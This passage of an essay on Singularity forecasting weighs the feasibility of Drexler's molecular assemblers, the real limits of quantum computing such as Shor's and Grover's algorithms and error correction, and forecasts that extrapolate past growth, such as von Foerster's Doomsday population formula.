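Most of that energy ends up as heat. If the machines give off 20 megajoules for each kilogram they build, roughly the energy steelmakers use per kilogram of steel, the doubling from half a ton to a ton would release 10 megawatts. That is enough to bring a ton of water from room temperature to a boil in about half a minute. Engineers could cool such a system, but they would probably have to slow it down or spread it out.

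Errors matter at least as much. If an arm misplaces one atom in a million, each copy contains about a thousand mistakes. Some would be harmless and a good design could tolerate others, but a copy that doesn't work makes no further copies. If half of all copies failed, the population after ten hours would be about 2 million instead of 69 billion.

None of this makes exponential manufacturing absurd, since bacteria already multiply exponentially. J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* uses a replicator that takes about 28 hours to copy itself, a hundred times longer than Drexler's. Even at that speed, one machine would grow into a population big enough to make everyday objects in 60 generations, or 69 days. The argument therefore holds even if Drexler's speed is much too optimistic, provided that somebody can build the first machine.

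### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley said that nobody could build such machines. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, and Drexler's book had drawn him into nanotechnology. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon people would see Drexler's tiny robots and answered "never".

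Smalley gave two reasons. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves perhaps five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. He argued that a robot would need a finger for each of those atoms to control the reaction, and that the fingers would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom being moved would bond to the finger and not come off in the right place.

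In 2003 Drexler replied in an open letter, which Baum's magazine, *Chemical & Engineering News*, printed with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to one another. Freitas and Merkle, who support Drexler, add that many reactions have only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it. Researchers had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle can sense and move individual atoms.

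Drexler clearly had the better of the argument about fingers. Stickiness certainly rules out some reactions, but Smalley's objection holds only if it rules out all the useful ones. The ribosome, found in every living cell, is a counterexample. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids, one at a time, into a protein with every atom in its proper place.

Smalley then changed his objection. He wrote that if assemblers worked like enzymes and ribosomes, they would need water, and that machinery that works in water can't make steel, silicon crystals or most of the materials of modern technology. He also asked where the robot would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones.

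Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would replace solvents and random motion, and computers and spare parts would deal with errors. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from gases, without water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) quotes a letter he wrote that year, saying he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. Smalley was wrong about enzymes too, since Alexander Klibanov of MIT had shown in the 1980s that many of them keep working in organic solvents.

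Smalley's last letter makes a better objection, using an analogy about boys and girls falling in love. Pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but often not the desired one, because all the nearby atoms have to move in the right way and the arm controls only a few of these motions. Drexler had said that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the engineer should choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley replied that the list of conditions and targets that work reliably might be very short.

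A chemist could answer this only by listing reactions that work, and in 2003 Drexler had calculations but no such list. He based his confidence that each step would be as reliable as a computer switch on his own technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

Freitas and Merkle point out that one working design would prove assemblers possible, whereas Smalley had to rule out every conceivable design. This is a fair objection to the claim that assemblers can never be built, but it doesn't support a forecast that they will arrive by a certain decade, since something possible can still take centuries.

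### Jones on a world that never stops shaking

Jones made a more careful objection in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He argued that Drexler's machines were the wrong kind of machine for their surroundings, though he did not think they would break any physical law.

He illustrated this with the kind of miniature submarine that magazines liked to show travelling through a patient's blood. At that size, water is effectively as thick as syrup. Water molecules bombard the hull from all sides, causing Brownian motion, and the parts inside constantly flex. Surfaces also attract one another strongly, so the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Cells cope because they use these effects. Proteins fold into shape because random motion lets them try out many arrangements, and sticky surfaces hold the right parts together.

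Drexler was annoyed. In a letter that Jones reprinted in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, he said that the submarine was an artist's fantasy that had nothing to do with him. He said that *Nanosystems* dealt with friction and thermal motion at length, and that ignoring them in molecular engineering would be like ignoring gravity in aeronautics. He also thought that artificial machines might end up as far from biology as a jet is from a bird. Jones conceded that Drexler understood the problems, but still thought it unwise to fight effects that cells exploit.

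They disagreed less than the tone suggests. A sealed factory with a vacuum inside avoids the drag of water and the bombardment by its molecules, and Jones wrote in Soft Machines' *Drexler responds* that he wouldn't rule out Drexler's scheme working in a vacuum at 3 degrees above absolute zero. The machine's atoms vibrate even in a vacuum, and cooling reduces the vibrations only slowly, because their size is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature. Cooling from room temperature to that of liquid nitrogen halves them. A tenfold reduction would require running the factory at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, which is expensive and not much use for medicine.

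In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones turned his doubts into research questions. One was whether the parts would keep their shape. Drexler's gears have a lot of surface for their size, and surface atoms often rearrange themselves. Some tiny diamonds, for example, form an outer layer resembling graphite. Another question was how much heat friction would produce. The estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations of sliding diamond. The factory would also need a motor and an inlet that admits the right molecules while keeping out practically all water and oxygen. Drexler had sketched both, but nobody had produced an atom-by-atom design for either.

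The remaining challenge was getting from existing tools to the first assembler. Freitas wanted to develop scanning microscopes until they could build with diamond directly. Drexler preferred to start with soft, wet machines like those in cells and use them to make harder ones. Jones couldn't see how engineers would move from the wet environment of the soft machines to the one the harder machines needed.

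Supporters called such problems "research challenges, not showstoppers" in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, and some of their replies were good. For instance, the gears of a medical robot would sit in sealed housings where proteins couldn't jam them. But a problem that isn't a showstopper can still take fifty years to solve. Jones said that if he refereed a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it and award $2 million for preliminary studies.

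Magazine editors were less careful. Foresight Institute's *which ways to advanced nanotechnology* reports that the contents page of a 2008 issue on the Singularity said tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". The subtitle of Jones's article in that issue said biological versions could repair the human body.

### How the story crossed the gap

*Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) also examines the missing route, in a study of how writers on nanotechnology use techniques from science fiction. The main technique is the novum, a single invention, such as a time machine, from which an author derives a whole imaginary world. Readers judge such a world by whether everything in it follows from the invention, and don't ask the author to show that the invention works.

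López finds the same structure in *Engines of Creation*, where the novum is the assembler. Drexler first redescribes the familiar world so that an assembler fits into it. Coal differs from diamonds, and sick tissue from healthy tissue, in how the atoms are arranged, so a machine that arranges atoms can produce wealth and health. He then presents engineering as the latest stage in a history of molecular machinery that began with the first self-copying molecules, so the assembler looks like the natural next step. In the last pages, great-grandchildren ask what life was like before "the Breakthrough".

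Drexler's respectable rivals wrote similarly. López compares Drexler's book with a report on a 2001 workshop sponsored by the US government. The report's editors were Mihail Roco, the leading promoter of the government's nanotechnology programme, and Bainbridge, the official who had funded Moravec. The report's novum is the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The contributors foresee an end to poverty, direct communication between brains, and humanity working like "a single distributed and interconnected 'brain'".

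López deliberately sets aside whether assemblers are feasible, so his analysis is no evidence against them. He objects that once the novum is assumed, its social benefits seem as certain as the invention itself, and social scientists are left to help the public accept it. His analysis also suggests testing any forecast of this kind by removing the invention and seeing how many of the other predictions remain, a test that would leave very little of *Engines of Creation*.

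### What the money bought

In 2001 the United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across government agencies. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had in mind Drexler's molecular manufacturing rather than products like stain-free trousers. But they mostly funded the sort of research that leads to such products.

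This was possible because the meaning of "nanotechnology" had changed. Drexler had introduced the word in the 1980s for technology based on assemblers. Officials came to use it for almost any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, including large parts of chemistry and materials science. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalled that the field grew explosively, partly because existing work was relabelled, while its promoters projected a trillion-dollar market within ten years. According to Jones, the products customers could buy in 2004 were stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes.

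The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* reports total funding of more than 45 billion dollars since 2001, including a record request of 2.2 billion for 2025. The National Institutes of Health account for over 900 million a year, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*, and much of the money therefore goes to medicine. The request for 2026 fell by about a third, to 1.45 billion, according to the Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*.

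In terms of the promise-requirement cycle, the bold promise helped win the money, and more modest results were enough to renew it. Some of those results are valuable. But very little of the money went to testing Drexler's proposal, so the fact that 45 billion dollars produced no assembler is much weaker evidence against assemblers than it sounds. Around 2016, a reader commenting on Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* compared Drexler's version of nanotechnology to nuclear rockets, which are not impossible but which almost nobody works on, and Jones agreed.

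### Atoms, DNA and proteins

Nobody has built an assembler, though published forecasts gave specific timeframes. In 2004, Jones's *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (Soft Machines) quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group of supporters, as saying that "a fabricator within a decade is plausible". Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019.

Freitas and Merkle based those dates on the gap between two toy replicators. The first hand-operated one, a set of blocks, was made in 1957, and the first automatic one, built from Lego, followed 45 years later, in 2002. Biologists had put together living amoebas from the parts of other amoebas in the early 1970s, and Freitas and Merkle added 45 years to that to predict when the first assembler would be built. It is unclear why the gap between two toys should predict the time from reassembled amoebas to an assembler.

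Direct work with single atoms has made real but narrow progress. In a comment on Jones's 2004 post, the physicist Philip Moriarty wrote that no one had yet demonstrated even one of the construction steps in *Nanosystems*. Four years later he won a British grant of about 1.5 million pounds to try. His group used a microscope tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by mechanical force alone, but didn't get as far as building with diamond.

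The most useful atomically precise products so far are electronic. Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney uses a microscope tip to strip chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and phosphorus atoms then settle in the gaps. The group made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom in 2012, and in 2025 Simmons's company reported a quantum processor with 11 quantum bits based on this method. But the tip works on only one small patch at a time, and the microscope can't make a copy of itself.

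Researchers have gone much further with the soft, wet machinery that Jones recommended and Drexler now also favours as a first stage. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape by adding short strands that pin it together. In 2017 a group at New York University made small DNA rafts that copied themselves. Their number doubled in each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and reached the millions within 24 cycles.

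The rafts copied themselves in a test tube according to Drexler's arithmetic, but they depended heavily on their feedstock. They were made of folded DNA tiles that the researchers had prepared and added to the solution. A raft could arrange tiles in its own pattern but couldn't make a tile, just as a robot that builds other robots from finished parts still needs factories to make those parts.

Protein design has advanced fastest, largely because of AI. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature, and in 2025 his group published enzymes, designed from scratch, that carry out a multi-step reaction. A laboratory can order the DNA for a new design and put it into bacteria, which can make the protein overnight. The bacteria serve as self-copying factories that the laboratory doesn't have to build. But Smalley's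 complaint about water still applies, and bacteria can't make a jet engine or a computer chip.

Freitas and Merkle thought that when assemblers arrived would depend far more on budgets than on technical difficulty. If they were right, a large supply of AI researchers could revive the project, starting with the simulations that Jones asked for. If Smalley was right that only a few reactions work reliably, more research would mainly confirm that sooner. So few people have tried that the evidence doesn't show who was right. Until somebody demonstrates a good range of working reactions, a forecaster has no grounds for assuming a factory that doubles every 17 minutes, and has to use the growth rates of mines, power stations and robot factories, which take months or years to build.

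## Quantum computing and the promise of unlimited computation

Many writers on the Singularity expect the quantum computer to take over when ordinary chips stop improving. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, wrote that Moore's Law had probably reached its limit, because engineers can't insulate parts only nanometres wide, but that "with the development of quantum computers, even this limit appears to be passable". They concluded that the Singularity now seemed inevitable. They also suggested that alien civilizations might have gone through theirs long ago and switched from radio to quantum entanglement, which would explain why astronomers hear nothing. (Entanglement links the results of measurements on distant particles, but physicists have proved that it can't carry a message by itself.)

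This reasoning treats a quantum computer as a faster version of an ordinary one. A quantum computer would be enormously faster at a few tasks, but it has no known advantage for most of the work computers do.

### Why it doesn't try every answer at once

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition and gives either 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. Ten qubits together have 1,024 amplitudes, one for each string of ten bits, and three hundred qubits have more amplitudes than the observable universe has atoms.

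A quantum computer can't simply test every answer at once and read off the right one, though popular accounts often say that it tries them all. Suppose a lock opens with one of 1,024 codes. A quantum computer can put all the codes into superposition and run the test on all of them together. But measurement then returns a single code at random, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, no better than a guess. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns at the top of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly "by just trying all solutions in parallel".

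A useful algorithm also needs interference. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same result can cancel out. For example, one common operation turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes of about 0.71 for both 0 and 1, and turns 1 into a superposition with amplitudes of about 0.71 and −0.71. Applying it once to a 0 gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured. Applying it twice gives 0 every time, because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. To solve a problem, researchers have to find a sequence of operations that makes the wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which ones are wrong. They have found such sequences for only some kinds of problem.

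### Factoring

Peter Shor found the most famous quantum algorithm in 1994. It splits a large number into its prime factors, which would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. As PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains, the algorithm works because factoring hides a repeating pattern.

The number 15 is small enough to show this. Take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every 4 steps. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. (If a starting number doesn't work, the computer tries another.)

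An RSA-2048 key contains a number of about 617 digits, and the pattern of remainders may take too many steps to repeat for any computer to count them. Shor's algorithm puts a very large range of exponents into superposition and computes the remainder for each. It then transforms the amplitudes so that they reinforce one another at frequencies that fit the pattern and cancel elsewhere. A measurement gives one of those frequencies, from which an ordinary computer can work out the length of the pattern and then the factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

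Doubling the length of the number to be factored makes Shor's algorithm take roughly eight times as many steps. With the standard method on ordinary computers, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work by about a billion. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do better, so the gain is relative to known methods. The algorithm itself is known to be correct. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote out the reasoning that leads from the repeating pattern to the factors in a form that a proof-checking program can verify.

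### Searching

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm applies to many more problems but provides a much smaller speedup. It finds the one correct key among N when the only way to identify it is to test keys.

With four keys, each starts with an amplitude of 0.5. The computer runs the test in superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude of the key that passes, so the correct key has −0.5 and the average is 0.25. Next it reflects every amplitude about that average. The three wrong keys go from 0.5 to 0, and the correct key goes from −0.5 to 1. One round is enough to find the correct key, while an ordinary computer needs a little over two tests on average.

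The more keys there are, the less each round adds to the correct key's amplitude. With N keys, every key starts with an amplitude of 1/√N, and a round adds at most about twice that to the correct key's amplitude, so the search takes on the order of √N rounds.

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Grover's algorithm could search them in about 2^64 rounds, or 1.8 × 10^19, but at a million rounds per second this would still take 585,000 years. Even that speed is optimistic, because each round has to run the whole cipher, and engineers usually allow a microsecond for a single cycle of error correction. Splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster, whereas a million ordinary computers speed up an ordinary search a million times. This is because the number of rounds each quantum computer needs falls only with the square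 root of its share of the keys. Switching to 256-bit keys would bring the number of rounds back up to 2^128.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a Google-led team (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that Shor's algorithm threatens the signatures that protect people's bitcoins, but that Grover's algorithm doesn't threaten Bitcoin mining, which is a search by trial and error.

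No quantum algorithm can do much better at this kind of search. In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof that every quantum algorithm needs on the order of √N looks. Suppose the algorithm runs on a list in which no key is correct. At each look, the machine spreads its amplitude over N places, and the squares of the amplitudes add up to 1. At least one place therefore has an average square, over all the looks, of 1/N or less, which means an amplitude of at most about 1/√N. If that place instead holds the correct key, each look changes the machine's state by only about 2/√N compared with the first run. After far fewer than √N looks, the two states are still almost the same, and no measurement can reliably tell them apart.

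The proof applies only to unstructured search. An algorithm can exploit a problem's structure, and may not need a quantum computer to do so. In October 2026, AI systems found a method for the logic problem 3-SAT that runs on ordinary computers and needs fewer steps than Grover's search when the problem is large enough.

### Exponential gains need a pattern

Shor's algorithm exploits a rare pattern, but for decades nobody knew whether quantum computers could be exponentially faster on random inputs, which have no pattern. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that they can't be for yes-or-no questions. Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof in November 2026. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues, who had settled a special case in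 August, then explained the proof for other experts in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026).

The theorem is about how many times a computer looks at its input, a long string of bits. If a quantum computer looks T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. PSI gives an example of such a polynomial: 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is one bit. An ordinary computer can estimate its value by first reading x₄, the bit that affects it most. The value lies between 0.6 and 0.9 if x₄ is 1, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if x₄ is 0, so reading that one bit is enough to show whether yes or no is more likely.

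The conjecture was that every polynomial of this kind whose value varies more than slightly has an influential bit, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the others barely matter. On most inputs, the number of looks it needs is at most a fixed power of T. That power could be large, so the theorem allows substantial quantum gains on random inputs, but not exponential ones.

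Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, argues that the proof of this conjecture rules out only a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted. He was replying to an AI researcher who told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose input has a pattern, or the simulation of chemistry, which generally doesn't depend on looking things up in an input. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum speed-up on random inputs for a problem where the computer has to find a solution.

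### A special machine and a general trend

Moore's Law was powerful because it applied to nearly every kind of computing. A company could buy a new computer every few years, and its old programs for payroll, weather or chess would all run faster. A quantum computer needs a special algorithm for each kind of problem, and often there isn't a good one. Blanc and colleagues note that after decades of work, many important problems still seem to have no efficient quantum algorithm, including the large family of puzzles and scheduling problems that computer scientists call NP-complete.

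Grover's algorithm does apply to many of them, but quantum computers are slow. Suppose an ordinary processor tests a billion candidates per second and a quantum computer completes a thousand rounds per second. The quantum computer is faster only if there are more than a trillion candidates, and searching a trillion takes either machine about 17 minutes. Against a data centre with a million ordinary processors, the break-even point is 10^24 candidates, and that search takes about 32 years.

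A defender of the story could point out that graphics chips are specialized too, and they kept AI growing after ordinary processors slowed down. Specialized hardware can indeed extend a trend if it suits the work behind it, and graphics chips are very good at the multiplications that make up neural networks. Quantum computers would need a similar match. One obstacle is that AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and loading that data into a quantum computer can take up the time that a quantum algorithm saves. Somebody may find a way around this, but a forecaster can't assume it just because ordinary chips have reached a limit.

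### What the hardware can do

Heat and vibration disturb qubits, and good hardware makes an error roughly once in a thousand operations. To correct these errors, engineers spread one logical qubit over many physical qubits. They can't keep spare copies because, as Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains, nobody can copy a qubit whose state is unknown, and measuring it ends the superposition. Engineers use extra qubits to check whether neighbouring ones still have the right relation to one another. A mismatch shows where an error probably happened without revealing the stored information. If the hardware is accurate enough, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. In 2024 Google built a logical qubit from 101 physical ones, and each increase in size roughly halved the error rate.

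Companies now often announce logical qubits, but the numbers are hard to compare. In September 2026, Infleqtion reported 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that Infleqtion's code can detect an error but not correct it. The usual remedy is to discard the run and start again, which works only for short calculations. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a detected error, only about one run in 23,000 completes a thousand steps without one.

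Quantinuum, which uses electrically trapped atoms, set a record for accuracy in the autumn. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) gives its failure rate as 0.0005 percent, or one in 200,000. But the experiment used 73 physical qubits to protect information and didn't calculate anything, as Naru News notes. In a separate project with the bank JPMorganChase, Quantinuum ran calculations on up to 12 logical qubits. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that the researchers did not establish protection against errors for the whole computation.

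The largest calculation so far came from IBM and the University of Chicago in November. Rojas (2026) reports in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that it used 70 logical qubits, with error rates about a tenth of those of the physical qubits. No ordinary computer could practically have done the same task, but the researchers could still assess the result's reliability statistically. The task has no everyday use, and they chose it because it is hard for ordinary computers.

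Some sceptics think that all such demonstrations will eventually fail. The philosopher Amit Hagar argued in July 2026 that all but one of the flagship results had either been matched by ordinary computers within eighteen months or been found to have a flaw. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Quantum’ Category*, disagrees, saying that the best recent experiments clearly beat any known method on ordinary computers. But he thinks that large error-corrected machines are still in the future and that "actual usefulness is still a question". Aaronson began investing in technology start-ups that month, so his caution about usefulness is stronger evidence than his confidence about the experiments.

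### How large a code-breaking machine would be

Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin would take about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate is a three-qubit operation usually built from several of the more basic T gates. IBM's run used 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates. Breaking the keys would therefore take about 17 times as many logical qubits, but about 200,000 times as many difficult operations, even if each Toffoli gate counted as only one T gate.

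It also needs far better error correction. If the calculation takes ten minutes and the machine checks for errors a million times per second, 1,200 logical qubits have about 700 billion chances to fail. The failure rate per check would have to be around one in a trillion. Enlarging the groups of physical qubits would help greatly, because the failure rate falls exponentially as they grow. Getting there from one in a thousand would take about thirty enlargements if each one halved the rate, or nine if better hardware let each one cut it tenfold.

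Meanwhile, the estimated number of physical qubits needed has dropped quickly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists an earlier estimate of 20 million for RSA-2048, which Google's Craig Gidney reduced to under a million in 2025. Two other papers lower the number much further by assuming different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses single atoms that the machine can rearrange during the calculation. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting circuits designed to make bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error, extremely rare.

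| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published estimate | RSA-2048 | about 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | less than a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Rearrangeable atoms | RSA-2048 | about 67,000 to 102,000 | slower operations |
| Rearrangeable atoms | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 19,000 to 26,000 | slower operations |
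| Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days, if bit-flips never happen |

Gidney's estimate assumes the same hardware quality as the earlier one, so the twentyfold improvement came entirely from better algorithms and codes. The lowest estimates depend on machines that nobody has built at this scale. The researchers who propose using rearrangeable atoms own shares in Oratomic, which is developing such computers. Still, the trend is clear enough that Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret and published only a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist.

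The arrival of a quantum computer that can break current encryption has been called "a singular discontinuity in the history of digital security". It would be serious, but there is a known remedy. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers already protects some internet traffic, and the rest of the world has to switch before such a machine arrives. Breaking older encryption would not speed up research.

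### How researchers describe the promise

Karami and Cramer (2026), in *The Quantum Hype in the Scientific Sphere*, studied 168 highly cited papers on quantum technology published from 2007 to 2023. They found 152 passages about future uses, of which 86 didn't name a specific use and only 13 were very specific. The most common promise was faster computation in certain tasks, which often weren't specified. Karami and Cramer had searched for abstracts containing words such as "application" and "use", so these figures don't show how common such promises are in the field as a whole.

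One of the passages, from a review in *Nature Photonics*, promised "exponentially faster operation for particular tasks such as factorizing, searching databases" and simulating quantum systems. Factoring belongs on that list, but searching doesn't, as Bennett and his colleagues had proved in a paper published at least ten years earlier. It isn't surprising that writers on the Singularity make the same mistake when it appears in a leading physics journal.

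The promise also broadened as it reached other fields. In 2008 a group of physicists wrote that quantum computers might solve "certain computational tasks" much more efficiently. By 2023 an article on technology in healthcare said that they could tackle "various computational tasks" and help people make critical decisions much faster. A 2022 review suggested that quantum computing could have a "multiplier effect" on AI. These are only a few examples, but they show how a forecaster could come to believe in a general-purpose successor to the chip that no one had demonstrated.

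Even people who study such stories can exaggerate. In *An integrated view of Quantum Technology*, Suter, Ma and colleagues compared 2,331 news articles with business reports and government documents, and found that the news coverage was the most balanced. But they say that Shor's algorithm could break any existing classical encryption used for digital communications. The algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, but provides no comparable attack on symmetric ciphers, such as those with 256-bit keys.

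Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, think that quantum technology is now roughly where nanotechnology was in the 2000s. Both terms cover a family of technologies with open-ended uses, and researchers in both fields compete for money, which rewards exaggeration. Supporters of a new technology also tend to tell investors that it is revolutionary and tell people who are worried about it that it is nothing unusual. But the early debate about nanotechnology was largely about health and the environment, while governments now discuss quantum technology mainly as a matter of national competition. By August 2023, at least 32 countries had a national quantum strategy or initiative.

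The promises have already produced demands for results, as the promise-requirement cycle would suggest. *Assessing the journey of technology hype in the field of quantum technology* (2023) found that high expectations had helped win support for quantum research, then led to arguments about whether the research would meet them. Some predictions have failed. Schradle, who considers much of this enthusiasm magical thinking, quotes a security consultant who had "no doubt" in 2019 that within five years a quantum computer would be able to steal cryptocurrency at the very least. Seven years later, no quantum computer can do this. Physicists quoted by Karami and Cramer made a narrower and more accurate forecast. They expected a grid of 49 qubits to outperform ordinary computers at one task, perhaps as early as 2017, and Google announced such a result with 53 qubits in 2019.

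The comparison with nanotechnology is a little unfair to quantum computing. Drexler never had a list of reactions he knew would work, while quantum researchers have algorithms with mathematical proofs. Companies are also spending money on the machine they promised, whereas very little of the nanotechnology budget went to assemblers.

### Molecules and materials

The best reason to want a quantum computer is to simulate other quantum systems, as Feynman suggested in the early 1980s. Electrons in a molecule are in superposition too, so an exact description of a molecule with 100 places that an electron can occupy or leave empty may need 2^100 amplitudes, or about 10^30 numbers. No ordinary computer can store that many, but 100 logical qubits can represent them all. A chemist doesn't have to read out every amplitude, because the useful result is often a single number, such as the molecule's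 energy.

Ordinary computers get around the problem with approximations, which are excellent for many molecules but poor when the electrons strongly affect one another, as in some catalysts and superconductors. A standard test case is the Fermi-Hubbard model, in which electrons hop around a grid and repel one another. Ordinary computers can handle a single row of sites quite easily, but a two-dimensional grid is much harder. Aaronson wrote in July 2026 that for some quantities in two dimensions, the best available estimates apparently now come from Quantinuum's and Google's quantum computers.

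Larger quantum computers could help chemists find better catalysts, battery materials and perhaps superconductors. They could also test some of the reactions that a molecular assembler would need, which would help show whether Smalley was right that only a few of them work reliably. Ordinary computers will be an alternative for this work, and their approximations keep improving. Whichever kind of computer finds a promising material, somebody still has to make it, check that it behaves as predicted, and work out how to produce it by the ton.

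## Dating the Singularity by extrapolating past growth

Most forecasters who put a date on the Singularity choose something that has grown, such as population or computing power, fit a curve to its past, and extend the curve to find the year when it becomes infinite or passes some threshold. Changing the quantity, the curve or the threshold can move the date by decades, even if the curve fits the past almost perfectly.

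### Henry Adams and the year 2025

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He measured progress by the world's coal output, which he estimated had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In 1909 he extended the law to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

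Steady doubling is exponential and never reaches infinity, so coal alone couldn't give Adams a date for it. He got one by assuming that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous phase. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next one about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead, the following phases would last 20 years and 4.5 years, and the limit would come around 2025.

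He borrowed the square roots from physics by analogy, but they make no sense as a law of history because the answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or 5 years.

### Doomsday on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used real data. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted them best:

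N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The population doubles whenever the time left halves, and becomes infinite when no time is left. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by only about 7 percent.

The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was a joke. The paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

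The table compares the formula with the real population at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula stayed within about 12 percent of the real population for forty years, but this partly hid its earlier failure to predict the growth rate. In the 1960s and 1970s, the real population grew at a record pace and was larger than the formula predicted. Its growth then slowed while the formula's sped up, and the formula's figure overtook the real population in the mid-1990s. By 1990 the formula already implied growth of 2.7 percent a year, while the real rate was about 1.7 percent.

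This explains why writers disagree about when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed dates it to around 1993. Someone watching the growth rate would have noticed the problem much sooner than someone watching the total.

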